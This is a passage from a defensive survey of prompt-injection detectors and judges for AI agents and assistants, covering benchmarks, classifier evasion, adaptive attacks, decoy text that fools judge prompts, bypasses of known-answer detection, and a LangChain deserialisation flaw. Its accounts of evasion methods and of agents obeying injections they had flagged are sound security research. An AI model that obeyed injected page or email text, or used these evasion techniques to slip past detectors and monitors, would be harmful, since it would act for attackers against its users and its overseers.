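*BrowseSafe++* addresses some of these criticisms. Of its 38,675 pairs of web pages, 32,187 use injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live sites between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept each injection word for word and rewrote the page around it to protect privacy.

They also rendered every page in four forms, because browser agents differ in what they read. Some read HTML, the code behind a page, and others read Markdown, a lightly formatted text version. Others use a screenshot or the accessibility tree, an outline of a page's elements that browsers build for screen readers. The researchers checked that the injection survived in all four forms.

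Chen and colleagues trained their text detector on 29,500 of the pairs and tested it on the remaining 9,175. The table shows its results at two thresholds, both fixed before the test. The recall figures can be calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates because half the test pages contain an injection.

| Page view | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall, stricter threshold | False-positive rate, stricter threshold |
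|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.0% | 1.4% | 97.2% | 0.8% |
| Markdown | 93.8% | 7.4% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| Accessibility tree | 91.9% | 5.8% | 83.5% | 1.2% |

The stricter threshold causes the detector to miss almost no additional attacks on HTML, but roughly one more in ten on the other two views. A developer who tested the detector on HTML and then installed it in an agent that reads Markdown would get five times the expected false alarms, even though the pages and injections were the same. For screenshots, the researchers trained a separate detector, which wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages.

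The small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, also beat every large general model that the researchers prompted to do the same job. GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 of those models in each text view, and it wrongly flagged about 14–15% of clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, against roughly $19 to $181 for the general models. Part of its detection lead may not carry over to other sites, because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test, which the general models had not seen.

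The benchmark uses real attacks, but only ones that automated tools had already detected. Candidate pages had either triggered an existing classifier or matched one of 25 text patterns. Three large models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of the six votes were yes. The test therefore leaves out any attack that both the classifier and the patterns missed, or that the large models failed to recognise, and recall on those attacks could be much lower.

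The injections also changed during the year. The researchers labelled each one by type, place on the page and goal, and by the end of 2025 they had seen 481 combinations of these labels. In the first three quarters of 2026 they saw 42, 72 and 19 new combinations. Because every injection has a date, someone could train a detector on earlier attacks and test it on later ones, which would be harder and more realistic than using a split that mixes the dates.

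### Evading a classifier and completing an attack

Hackett and colleagues altered the attack text to get it past the detector, rather than testing only fixed attacks. They tested six systems: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, two versions of Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard and Vijil's classifier. The test set contained 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its own safety rules. They tested NeMo Guard only on the jailbreaks and Protect AI's second version only on the injections.

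The alterations were of two broad kinds, changes to characters and changes to words. For injections, the average evasion rate per system ranged from 20% to 88% under character changes and from 3% to 95% under word changes. For jailbreaks, it ranged from 51% to 92% under character changes and from 13% to 65% under word changes. Systems that resisted one kind of change often did badly on the other. All five systems tested on injections let through more than 60% on average under at least one kind of change.

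As a baseline for these rates, the systems detected between 38% and nearly 100% of unaltered injections. (These percentages appear to come from a slightly larger set of 650 attacks, so the comparison is rough.) The system with the 20% average had already missed about 16% of the unaltered attacks, so the character changes barely reduced its detection rate. An attacker has little reason to alter anything when a system misses most attacks as written.

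An evasion in this study means only that the classifier labelled an altered prompt as benign. Hackett and colleagues did some checks that altered prompts still worked, but they say the effect of the alterations on the attacks needs more rigorous measurement. A change that confuses the classifier can also confuse the model, or remove the words that made the attack effective. In the LLMail-Inject contest, too, emails that evaded the detectors were on the whole worse at triggering the tool. An evasion rate of 88% therefore doesn't mean that 88% of attacks would make Dana's assistant send something.

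A model can also follow an injection that it recognizes as an attack when asked to classify the page. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen language models the same pages twice, once to classify and once while carrying out a user's task. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. *BASIS* (2026) uses one probe to predict whether an injection is present and another to predict whether it would work. It counts blocking an email over an injection that the assistant would have ignored as a separate kind of error, because the user loses the email and the block prevents nothing.

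Hackett and colleagues also found that an open classifier can help an attacker evade a closed one. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label, which reveals little about which words influence it. When the researchers used an open classifier to identify influential words, the evasion rate for injections against Azure's detector rose for seven of the eight methods they tried, by about 1 to 10 percentage points. Keeping a detector's scores secret helps less if a similar detector is free to download. The researchers began notifying the vendors in February 2024, and all the vendors agreed to publication.

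### Attackers who can see the score

Nasr and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the injected task. This was a harder goal for the attacker, because the text had to get past the detector and still steer the model. They used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, chat and travel tools.

Their automated attack is a search in which one language model proposes a batch of texts and the program runs them against the protected agent. A second model rates how close each text came, and the program returns the most promising ones to the first model with notes on what happened. The attacker also sees the detector's confidence score and whether it raised a flag. The search can make up to 800 queries per case. The researchers assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence holds,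 not how much computing it takes to break.

The table gives their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The static column uses a single attack template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Detector | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
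| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the adaptive attacks' success rate as above 90% against three of the detectors and 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard is the clearest example of how static results can mislead, because it had stopped every static attack. It also resisted the adaptive search better than the others, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, against 74% without it. Prompt Guard barely interfered with ordinary work but did little to stop the attacks. The researchers doubt that the detectors' small gains in robustness would survive tuning to a tolerable false-positive rate.

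The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of detector. With GPT-5 Mini, the static template never worked, with or without a detector. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases without a detector and in 49% to 81% with one. The 81% was with Protect AI's classifier. The researchers excluded tasks that this classifier made impossible by redacting the data the attacker wanted, so its percentages cover a slightly different set of cases, and the higher rate does not show that it helped the attacker.

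A real attacker may lack these advantages, so 90% may not be a good forecast. Someone who emails Dana doesn't see a confidence score, and her company might notice hundreds of odd messages from one sender. But the search rarely needed its full budget. The median successful search took 21 to 46 queries, depending on the detector. An attacker could also practise on the detectors themselves instead of on Dana, because Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all open. The attacker would still have to guess which model and which instructions sit behind the detector.

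People also beat the detectors without seeing any scores. More than 500 entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know which defences were active. The researchers compared the contestants with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of the 29.

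Success rates per submission in the contest were far lower. Oddly, for five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard than without it. The most likely explanation is a difference in who entered or how much practice they had, which is a good reason to ignore per-submission contest rates when judging a detector.

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against combinations of several detectors, though they give no separate success rates for these. The result is plausible, because three of the four detectors are small classifiers fine-tuned on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. Detectors this similar probably miss many of the same attacks, and an attacker who can see all their scores can search for text that passes all of them.

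The researchers still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because they are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The static results only partly support this view. Protect AI's classifier halved the success of a well-known template and PIGuard eliminated it, but the other two detectors barely reduced it.

### A 2026 classifier under adaptive attack

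Developers have had more than a year to respond to those results, but few have published an adaptive test of a new classifier. Such tests are hard to run properly. *RAISED* (2026), which trains the agent's own model to resist injections and uses no separate classifier, tried an automated adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the defended models. It limits its claims to static attacks, on the grounds that a failed search is no evidence of robustness. *BASIS* includes adaptive attacks and reports strong defence against injections that would otherwise have succeeded, but it is a different kind of detector because it reads the internal activations of the model it protects.

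*BrowseSafe++* provides the clearest test of a 2026 text classifier. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and attacked it on 1,024 tasks. The detector read the Markdown version of each page and replaced any page it flagged with a notice. The attacker began with the original injection and could revise it up to 63 times. After each failure, one model reviewed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection. As the paper describes the design, this feedback came from the agent's run, not the detector's score, so the attacker knew less than the one in Nasr and colleagues' experiment.

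| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, an excellent result for a static test. But when the attacker could revise the injections, it succeeded on 862 of the 1,024 tasks by the 64th attempt. In 848 of those, the successful page passed the detector. In the other 14, the detector blocked the page but the attacker still achieved its goal, for example because the goal was to disrupt the user's task.

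The first row also shows that a static test can make vulnerable agents look nearly safe. With no detector, real injections replayed exactly as found succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against each of seven agents. After revision, their success rates ranged from 31% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% against Moonshot's Kimi K2.

BrowseSafe-Guard raised the attacker's mean number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting each failed attack as 64 attempts. It helped more against attacks that had to change something, such as sending a message or altering a file, where it cut success from 82% to 67%. Against attacks that only had to corrupt the agent's answer, success fell from 98% to 91%. The gap in attack success between the protected and unprotected agents was 19 points after eight attempts and 9 points after 64, so the detector helps most against an attacker who gives up early or can't see what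 went wrong.

Results seem to have improved since 2025, mainly because detectors now interfere less with the agent's ordinary work. In the 2025 test, PIGuard reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, but the agent lost nearly half its useful work. In the 2026 test, BrowseSafe-Guard reduced the success rate from 94% to 84% and lowered completion of ordinary tasks by about seven percentage points. We can't tell from these figures which detector is stronger, because the tests used different agents and tasks, and the attacker had 800 queries in 2025 but 64 attempts in 2026. The success rate against BrowseSafe-Guard was also still rising when the researchers stopped, from 70% after 16 attempts to 84% after 64.

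## Model judges and the code that reads their verdicts

A model judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to decide whether a text or an action is malicious. In *BrowseSafe++*, judges did worse and cost more than the small trained detector, but they need no training set, and a developer can include the user's request in the prompt. A classifier that receives only the caterer's message has no information that Dana wanted a summary and not a reply.

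A trained classifier always produces a number, whereas a judge produces text. Code has to turn this text into a decision, and it can produce the wrong decision even when the judge is right.

### From suspect text to a decision

Suppose Dana's company puts a judge in front of her assistant. Code copies the caterer's message into a prompt that explains the task and specifies the form of the answer, such as a score from 0 to 1. A verdict parser then looks for the score in the judge's answer, and a final step compares that score with a threshold.

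The caterer's text enters at the first step, so every later step depends partly on it. The judge is the same kind of program as the assistant it protects, so a hostile message can make the judge write 0.1 where it should have written 0.9. The message can also change the format, so that the judge writes a sentence where the parser expects a number. A developer will probably notice the format problem first, because it causes errors, while a wrong score in the right format looks like any other score.

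### Rebuff's one-number verdict

Gakh and Bahsi found both problems in Rebuff when they tested it on their 11,000 prompt leaks. Rebuff's model-based scanner sends each text to an OpenAI model, with a prompt that gives the model the role of a security system. The prompt defines 1.0 as a likely attack, 0.5 as a possible one and 0.0 as certainly harmless. It includes five examples and an instruction to return only a single number.

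| Judge's model | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.9 (default) | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.802 (tuned) | 91.4% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 (default) | 63.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.752 (tuned) | 86.8% | 2.1% |

With GPT-3.5, the scanner flagged about half of the harmless requests, which made it useless in practice. The researchers note that GPT-3.5 could not explain the term "prompt injection" when asked. GPT-4o was far more selective, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.752 caught another 23% of the attacks, so GPT-4o must have scored about 2,500 of them between those values. The prompt never defines what a score of 0.8 means, so there was little reason to expect the default threshold to suit the scores. As with the similarity searches, the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same samples they used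 to report results.

GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, sometimes returned no number. Some attacks told the assistant to open its answer with an agreeable phrase, and the judge wrote the phrase itself. Others made the judge print its own instructions. Rebuff's code tried to convert these answers to a number, which raised an error that the code didn't handle. These attacks targeted the assistant and disrupted the judge only by accident.

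Rebuff has a second weakness, which raises no error. It inserted the suspect text into its prompt unchanged, and only the prompt's layout indicated which text the judge should score. In manual tests, Gakh and Bahsi added text that imitated this layout, and the judge scored a harmless decoy instead of the attack. It returned a low score in the correct format, so Rebuff passed the whole text on, and the attack still worked on the assistant's model. GPT-4o had resisted the accidental disruptions, but this method worked on it too. Gakh and Bahsi therefore blame the prompt template, not the quality of the model.

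They propose removing the template's field labels from the suspect text before inserting it. Because a model may treat a similar label as equivalent, they would also remove line breaks, which can look like boundaries between fields. They don't report testing either fix. They notified Rebuff's developers but got no reply, and the project appeared not to have been updated since January 2024. Anyone still running Rebuff would probably have to make the fixes themselves.

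The weakness also affects the combined policy that Gakh and Bahsi recommend, in which a trained classifier's alarm counts only if the judge agrees. The rule reduces false alarms, but an attacker who fools the judge also cancels the classifier's alarm, leaving only the other checks to catch the attack. The policy had high recall in their test, but the test included no attacks adapted to fool the judge.

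### When code can't read the verdict

When an error occurs, a check fails open if it allows the text and fails closed if it blocks it. A scanner like Rebuff's fails open if it scores an unreadable answer as zero, and fails closed if it scores it as one. In describing their method, Gakh and Bahsi say errors were scored as zero, but in their results section they say errors were scored as one. They don't report how many errors occurred or give separate figures for each choice, so the effect on the GPT-3.5 recall figures is unknown. When they compared whole tools, they assumed a repaired Rebuff that treats such errors as malicious.

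Suppose Dana's company receives 100 attacks and 9,900 harmless messages in a month, and the judge gives an unreadable answer for 5 of the attacks and 99 of the harmless messages. If the code fails open, it lets those 5 attacks through. If it fails closed, it holds back those 99 harmless messages.

Those rates would change if someone were trying to get past the judge. Once an attacker finds text that reliably breaks the verdict, a scanner that fails open will pass every attack that includes it, while one that fails closed will block them. This is a strong reason for a security check to fail closed.

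Failing closed causes problems besides extra false alarms. If the company that hosts the judge has an outage, every message waits until the service returns. An outsider can also trigger the block deliberately. For example, someone who can comment on a shared document could include text that breaks the judge, and the assistant would then refuse to open the document for anyone.

How much disruption failing closed causes depends on what the system blocks. If the judge fails on an email, the assistant can leave it out of the summary and tell Dana it did so, and she can still read it herself. If the judge fails on a proposed reply, the assistant can ask her before sending it. Both options fail closed without losing the message. A service that processes thousands of documents overnight has nobody to ask, so its developers need to plan for a backlog.

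Neither policy helps with the decoy, because the parser receives a valid number and no error occurs.

### Testing with a secret answer

Known-answer detection gives a model a trivial task and checks whether the suspect text disrupts it, rather than asking the model for a verdict. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Code generates a random key, typically seven letters, tells a separate detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then appends the suspect text. The code treats the text as clean if the key appears in the output and flags it if the key is missing, because the model has then probably followed an instruction in the text.

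The parser only has to search the model's answer for the key. An answer without the key counts as an attack, so the method also fails closed when the model writes something unexpected. DataSentinel, a 2025 detector, strengthens this method by fine-tuning the detection model to be unusually easy to distract. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, it caught every attack of a standard type and wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts.

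Their criticism concerns the assumption that the key appears only when the model has ignored the suspect text. The attacker doesn't know the key, but it is in the same prompt as the attacker's text, where the model can use it. Hostile text can therefore lead the detection model to return the key and still give the assistant a different instruction. They express the share of attacks missed as

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂ × I

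Here ε₁ is the probability that the detection model carries out the test task despite the attack, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the attacker's instruction instead. I is 1 if following that instruction produces the key, and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordinary attack I is 0, so only ε₁ matters. Fine-tuning makes ε₁ very small by making the model more likely to follow the attacker, which raises ε₂. If an attacker arranges for I to be 1, the higher ε₂ helps the attacker.

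Choudhary and colleagues tested this on DataSentinel's published model, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. They assumed an attacker who knows the wording of the test but not the key, and they wrote the attack by hand. They ran 600 samples for each of seven injected tasks. DataSentinel detected between 1% and 13% of the attacks on six tasks and 53.5% on the seventh, summarisation, which its developers had used in training.

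The texts also had to work on the model that the detector protects. The researchers tested four such models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and scored each attack on whether it passed the detector and how well the model then did the attacker's task. Scores ranged from 9% to 89%. The tasks were text exercises such as spam detection and grammar correction, so the scores don't show how often an attack would make an agent send an email or move money.

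The original Mistral model missed at most 12% of the same attacks, but mainly because it flagged nearly everything, including between 79% and 100% of clean texts. It is therefore misleading to conclude from this comparison, as the researchers do, that fine-tuning made the detector worse. The stronger evidence is that the fine-tuned detector missed no cases of a standard attack but missed 46% or more of the cases of an adapted one.

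Nasr and colleagues reached a similar result with an automated attack, which bypassed DataSentinel in every case they tested.

Choudhary and colleagues consider three fixes and expect little from any of them. Training on adapted attacks would cover only some of the practically unlimited wordings of the same trick. Keeping the test instruction secret would still leave a difference between a test and a real task, which is all the attacker's text needs to respond to. Testing each passage separately would be slow for long documents, and it assumes that some passage would trigger the detector on its own. They conclude that a robust detector can't depend on the model following hostile instructions, and without that requirement the detection model is an ordinary judge again.

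### Stronger judges under adaptive attack

Results for ordinary judges have improved considerably since Rebuff. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier judges failed because they used weak models and careless prompts. PromptArmor prompts an off-the-shelf model to check whether a piece of data contains an injection and to quote any it finds. Code then deletes the quoted text and passes the rest to the agent, so the user's task can continue.

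The test used AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 running the agent. Without a defence, at least one of four standard attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as the judge, the attack success rate and the miss rate were both below 0.5%, and the false positive rate was below 0.6%. DataSentinel missed 49% of attacks in the same test.

GPT-4.1 therefore recognised attacks when acting as a judge that it often followed when acting as an agent, and the models in *BrowseSafe++* did the same. Model size also mattered. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the version with 32 billion parameters came close to GPT-4.1, while the one with 0.6 billion flagged 63% of clean data. Letting the small model reason first shifted its errors from false positives to missed attacks, and it missed 76% of them. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of attacks. Adding a definition of prompt injection to its prompt cut that to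 16% but raised false positives from almost zero to 11%.

PromptArmor's code also has to find the text that the judge quoted and remove it. Judges often change spaces or punctuation when quoting, so the code searches for the same words in the same order with any characters between them. This could delete harmless text if the judge returned a few common words that occur far apart. A hostile message that influences the quotation can therefore influence what the code removes.

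Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, designed a judge for long documents that runs after the agent has proposed an action. A separate model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first processes the documents and the action together. Code then uses this model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects its processing of the action, to find the passages most likely to have caused the action. By default, the code keeps three passages of 210 tokens each. The judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, receives these passages, a summary of the user's request, the proposed action and a list of rules. It writes a short explanation, then either "No", or "Yes" with the suspected injection.

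In Dana's case, this judge would be shown that she asked for a summary and that the assistant was about to send the caterer a reply. That mismatch is better evidence of an injection than anything in the wording of the message. But the selection step could leave the hostile passage out of what the judge is shown.

The selection seems to help with long texts. On a set of government reports, one type of attack succeeded 86% of the time without a defence, 85% with PromptArmor and 6% with AgentWatcher. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 14–15% of the time with PromptArmor, against 22% with no defence. This is far worse than Shi and colleagues' own result. The two teams used different models for the agent, and Wang and colleagues ran PromptArmor from another project's code, so a different judge model or different settings could explain much of the gap.

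Both teams also tried attacks adapted to their judges.

| | PromptArmor | AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
| Protected model | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
| Task | AgentDojo | Code completion, one dataset |
| Attacks | One automated search, best five templates | Four handwritten strategies, two automated searches |
| Query budget | Not stated | Not stated |
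| Success without the judge | 37% | 21–60% |
| Success with the judge | 0.3% | 3–9% |

These are good results, and they show that a capable judge doesn't fail at the first attempt to influence it. But they are harder to interpret than Nasr and colleagues' 800-query search against trained classifiers. Neither team states how many attempts its searches made, so the searches may have failed because the judge was robust or because they stopped early.

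The search against PromptArmor found fairly weak attacks. On an unprotected agent, its templates succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates that the same method developed against that agent. They also rarely evaded the judge, which still caught about 98% of the contaminated data. A better search might find templates that remain effective against the agent and also evade the judge.

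AgentWatcher's low attack success rates partly reflect attacks that were weak even without the judge. In its worst case, success fell from 22% without the judge to 9% with it, so about two in five of the attacks that would have worked still did. The judge did better against the automated searches, cutting success from 55–60% to 6–8%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks remain very hard to defend against.

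AgentWatcher averaged 8.2 seconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest running it only before risky actions, such as executing a command or pushing code.

For agents that use tools, one of the judge's rules exempts content from a source the user named, so if Dana asks the assistant to read the caterer's email, instructions in that email don't count as an injection. The rule prevents many false alarms, but it also exempts an attacker whose message the user asks for. Without a suitable exemption, the judge can be too strict. In one test, it flagged a harmless email in which a friend asked the user to buy a light bulb and offered the use of an account to pay for it, though even a person would need to know more about the friend to be sure the email was harmless.

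### Repairing the parser and protecting the judgement

A strict verdict schema defines every answer the parser will accept, such as only "yes" or "no". The parser should compare the whole answer with the schema, because a search for "no" might find it in the middle of an explanation. If the verdict is a number, the code should check that it lies between 0 and 1. Many programming languages have a special "not a number" value (NaN) that converts as a number but fails every comparison with a threshold, so a careless check would let the message through.

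Some model services can enforce a schema while the model writes, by ruling out any next token that would break the format. This would have prevented Rebuff's conversion error, but it would also have hidden evidence that the attack had diverted the judge. The judge would have had to write a number instead of an agreeable phrase, and the parser would have received a valid score that might not have been high.

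Reading label probabilities can recover some of that evidence. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Code can read the probabilities of the two labels directly and calculate a score and a check on the format:

p = P(malicious) / (P(malicious) + P(benign))

m = P(malicious) + P(benign)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.93 for "malicious" and 0.05 for "benign". Then p is about 0.95 and m is 0.98, so the judge was very likely to give one of the two expected answers. If the probabilities are instead 0.0001 and 0.0003, p is 0.25, which looks like an ordinary benign verdict, but m is only 0.0004, so the judge was almost certainly about to write something else.

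Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, ran into this problem with guards that screen prompts for harmful content. Code reads these guards' verdicts in the same way as an injection detector's. One guard writes two line breaks before its verdict, so when the researchers read the probabilities at the first position, they measured a block rate of zero, although the guard blocks almost everything. They now report the average m for every run and treat a value well below 1 as a format failure. A deployed system could apply the same check to each message.

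This method needs a judge whose developer exposes the probabilities, and the code must be able to locate the verdict in the output. That is harder if the judge writes an explanation first, as AgentWatcher's does. Skipping the explanation may reduce accuracy, since in Shi and colleagues' test, reasoning cut the mid-sized Qwen3 model's miss rate from 27% to 16%.

Whichever method the parser uses, it should return a third result, "no verdict", when it can't read a verdict, and never substitute a score. The developer can then decide whether to retry, block or ask a person, and can count how often this happens. A sudden rise in the count might mean an outage, a model update that changed the format, or an attack. If the parser records these cases as zeros or ones, the developer can't tell them from real verdicts.

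Schemas, label probabilities and error states can fix problems in the code that reads the verdict, but they can't correct a judge that confidently returns the wrong label in a valid format, as Rebuff's judge did with the decoy.

Separating the suspect text from the rest of the prompt is meant to protect the judgement itself. Wang and colleagues put markers before and after the untrusted passages and credit them for AgentWatcher's resistance to adapted attacks. An attacker can imitate fixed markers, so a developer might generate a random one for each check, or encode the text so that its line breaks and quotation marks can't pass for part of the prompt. Even if code guarantees that the markers are in the right places, the judge may not treat everything between them as data. Removing labels and line breaks, as Gakh and Bahsi propose, has the same limit. It makes one kind of imitation harder,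 but the judge still has to process the rest of the hostile text to give a verdict.

A judgement can also fail without any attempt to influence it. Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts that a guard labelled safe even though their harmful content was detectable in its internal activations. For one kind of disguised text, they found 8 such cases per 100 harmful prompts with one guard and 7 with the other, and none came from misreading the guard's verdict.

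## How links and data formats in model output can be exploited

A verdict parser only has to find a label or a number in the model's output. Programs that display an assistant's answers or store its records accept much richer formats, in which a few characters can create a link, load an image or build a new object in memory. An outsider who can influence those characters can therefore affect what the program does.

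### Syntax that makes a program act

Every such format reserves some characters or words for structure. SQL reserves the apostrophe that caused trouble in the name O'Brien. HTML reserves angle brackets for the tags that build a web page, and Markdown reserves certain punctuation for links and images. A program that saves its internal objects as text also needs a marker to distinguish them from ordinary data of the same shape.

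To include a reserved character as ordinary text, a program has to escape it, which means writing it in a substitute form that the reading program converts back. For example, a web page that displays an angle bracket contains a short code in its place. The program that writes the text has to do the escaping, because only that program has the content and the structure separately. Once they are combined in a single string, the reading program can tell them apart only by syntax.

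A language model skips this step, so the code that displays Dana's summary can't distinguish a link the developer wanted from one the caterer asked for. If the code makes links clickable, it makes both clickable.

OWASP calls this weakness improper output handling, and defines it as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it reaches other components. Whoever controls the prompt can steer the output, so passing it on unchecked is similar to giving that person indirect access to the next program's functions. The caterer can't edit the page where Dana reads her summary, but can influence what appears there by emailing the model that writes it. Even an accurate answer can do damage when a program processes it. OWASP distinguishes this weakness from overreliance, in which people trust a model's answers too much.

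OWASP's examples cover several destinations:

| Where the output goes | What can happen |
|---|---|
| A command line, or a function that runs code | The attacker's code runs on the server |
| A web page | The attacker's script runs in a reader's browser, an attack called cross-site scripting |
| A database query | The output changes what the query does |
| A file path | The path leads outside the folder the developer intended |
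| An email template | The company's own mailing becomes a phishing attack |

Each program that receives model output gives special meaning to different characters, so text that is harmless on a web page can be dangerous in a query. A developer therefore has to escape output for the program that will receive it. The damage is worse if the model has more privileges than the person using it, or if outsiders can reach the model through indirect prompt injection.

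OWASP moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth in its 2026 list, the largest fall of any entry, but also widened the category. It now explicitly includes programs that display a model's output and automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in it, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti, a security vendor, attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. The ranking is based three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and only one-quarter on recorded incidents.

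### Broken output and valid output

If the assistant leaves a bracket out of a link in Dana's summary, she sees stray punctuation where the link should be. In a program that expects an object with named fields, a missing bracket would instead make the parser stop with an error. The program can then reject the output and ask the model to try again.

Now suppose the link is correctly formed but leads to the caterer's website, and its address contains the subject of Dana's next meeting. A web address can carry data as well as identify a page, and the site's owner can read the whole address in the server's log. Neither Dana nor the developer agreed to send her data there, but the link is still valid because Markdown has no rules about where data may be sent.

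A check on the format will pass this link, and forcing the model to write only valid output won't change where the link leads.

One of OWASP's examples requires no attacker. A chatbot's model passes its response directly to an extension that also has administrative functions. The extension accepts the response as a command and shuts down for maintenance, although no administrator issued that command.

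A useful check must compare the output with what the user or developer authorised, such as the sites a link may lead to or the kinds of object a record may contain. Two flaws disclosed in 2025 show how such a check can go wrong in widely used software. One was in LangChain's code for saving and loading objects, and the other was in Microsoft's handling of links and images in a chat assistant's answers.

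### A missing escape in LangChain

LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications on language models. It handles messages, tool calls, logs and stored conversations, so it often has to save objects as text (serialisation) and rebuild them later (deserialisation). In December 2025, LangChain's maintainers disclosed a flaw in this process in langchain-core, the package that contains the framework's basic functions. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-68664 in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found it, cited public statistics showing about 847 million downloads of LangChain, 98 million of them in the previous month.

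When LangChain saves one of its own objects, it writes a dictionary (a set of named fields) that includes a reserved key. When the loader finds that key, it rebuilds an object instead of returning plain data. The save functions also accept ordinary dictionaries, such as details about a message, but they did not escape those that contained the reserved key, so the loader treated them as LangChain's own objects. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in the open-source vulnerability database OSV as *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), identifies this missing escape as the core of the problem.

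Saving and loading should leave ordinary data as it was. For any dictionary d,

load(save(d)) = d

Suppose the dictionary d records that an email came from the caterer and concerns lunch. Saving and then loading d should produce a dictionary with the same two facts. Because of the flaw, any dictionary that contained the reserved key could come back as an object instead. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if it loaded only text it had saved itself, which most developers would consider safe.

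Cyata's researcher started with the loading functions, an obvious place to look for this kind of flaw, but the flaw was in the save functions. Cyata says it went unnoticed for about two and a half years because missing code is much harder to spot than faulty code, especially for someone auditing a different function.

### From a model's response to a trusted object

An application's exposure depended on which parts of LangChain it used. Cyata counted twelve vulnerable uses in the advisory. In some, the developer deliberately loads data from an untrusted source, such as a shared collection of prompts. In others, LangChain saves and loads data as part of an ordinary feature, such as message history or an older version of event streaming, which reports an application's progress as it runs. Developers who used these features might not have known that their application was loading objects. The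 newer version of event streaming was not vulnerable.

The maintainers consider the model's response the most common route for an attack. A LangChain response has text and fields for extra arguments and metadata, and an attacker may be able to influence those fields through prompt injection. If Dana's assistant had used a vulnerable version, a hostile email might have led the model to put the reserved key in one of those fields. A streaming feature could then have saved the response and loaded it again, creating an object the attacker had specified.

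It is hard to judge how practical this route was. The advisory gives no success rate, and Cyata held back its exploit code to give companies time to update. An attack would also require the application to put model output into the vulnerable fields. Neither account mentions an attack on a real application.

The loader accepted only classes (types of object) from an approved set of packages, but within that set the attacker could choose the class and its settings. According to Cyata, most of these classes do nothing harmful when the loader creates them, but a few have side effects such as a network request or a file operation.

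The theft of secrets was a more direct danger. Servers often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, which are settings that a running program can read. LangChain's saved format includes a placeholder for a secret, and by default the loader would replace it with the value of an environment variable. An attacker who got such a placeholder into the data could make the application load a real key. The attacker would still need a way to get the key out, such as a reply that included it or a network request made by a new object.

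Sources disagree about whether an attacker could also run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* describes the flaw as allowing remote attackers to execute arbitrary code. Cyata reports that one approved class can hold a template that runs code when a program fills it in, but its researcher found no way to trigger this through loading alone. The application would have to use the template afterwards. The maintainers' advisory doesn't list code execution among the flaw's direct effects and mentions it only when explaining why the loader now blocks such templates. Cyata's version is better supported, because its researcher was trying to achieve code execution and reported not managing it.

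The maintainers and Red Hat rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 8.2. The ratings differ only on whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. The higher rating seems right for an application whose environment variables contain keys to other services. Neither score reflects how many applications were exposed.

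### Two rounds of repairs

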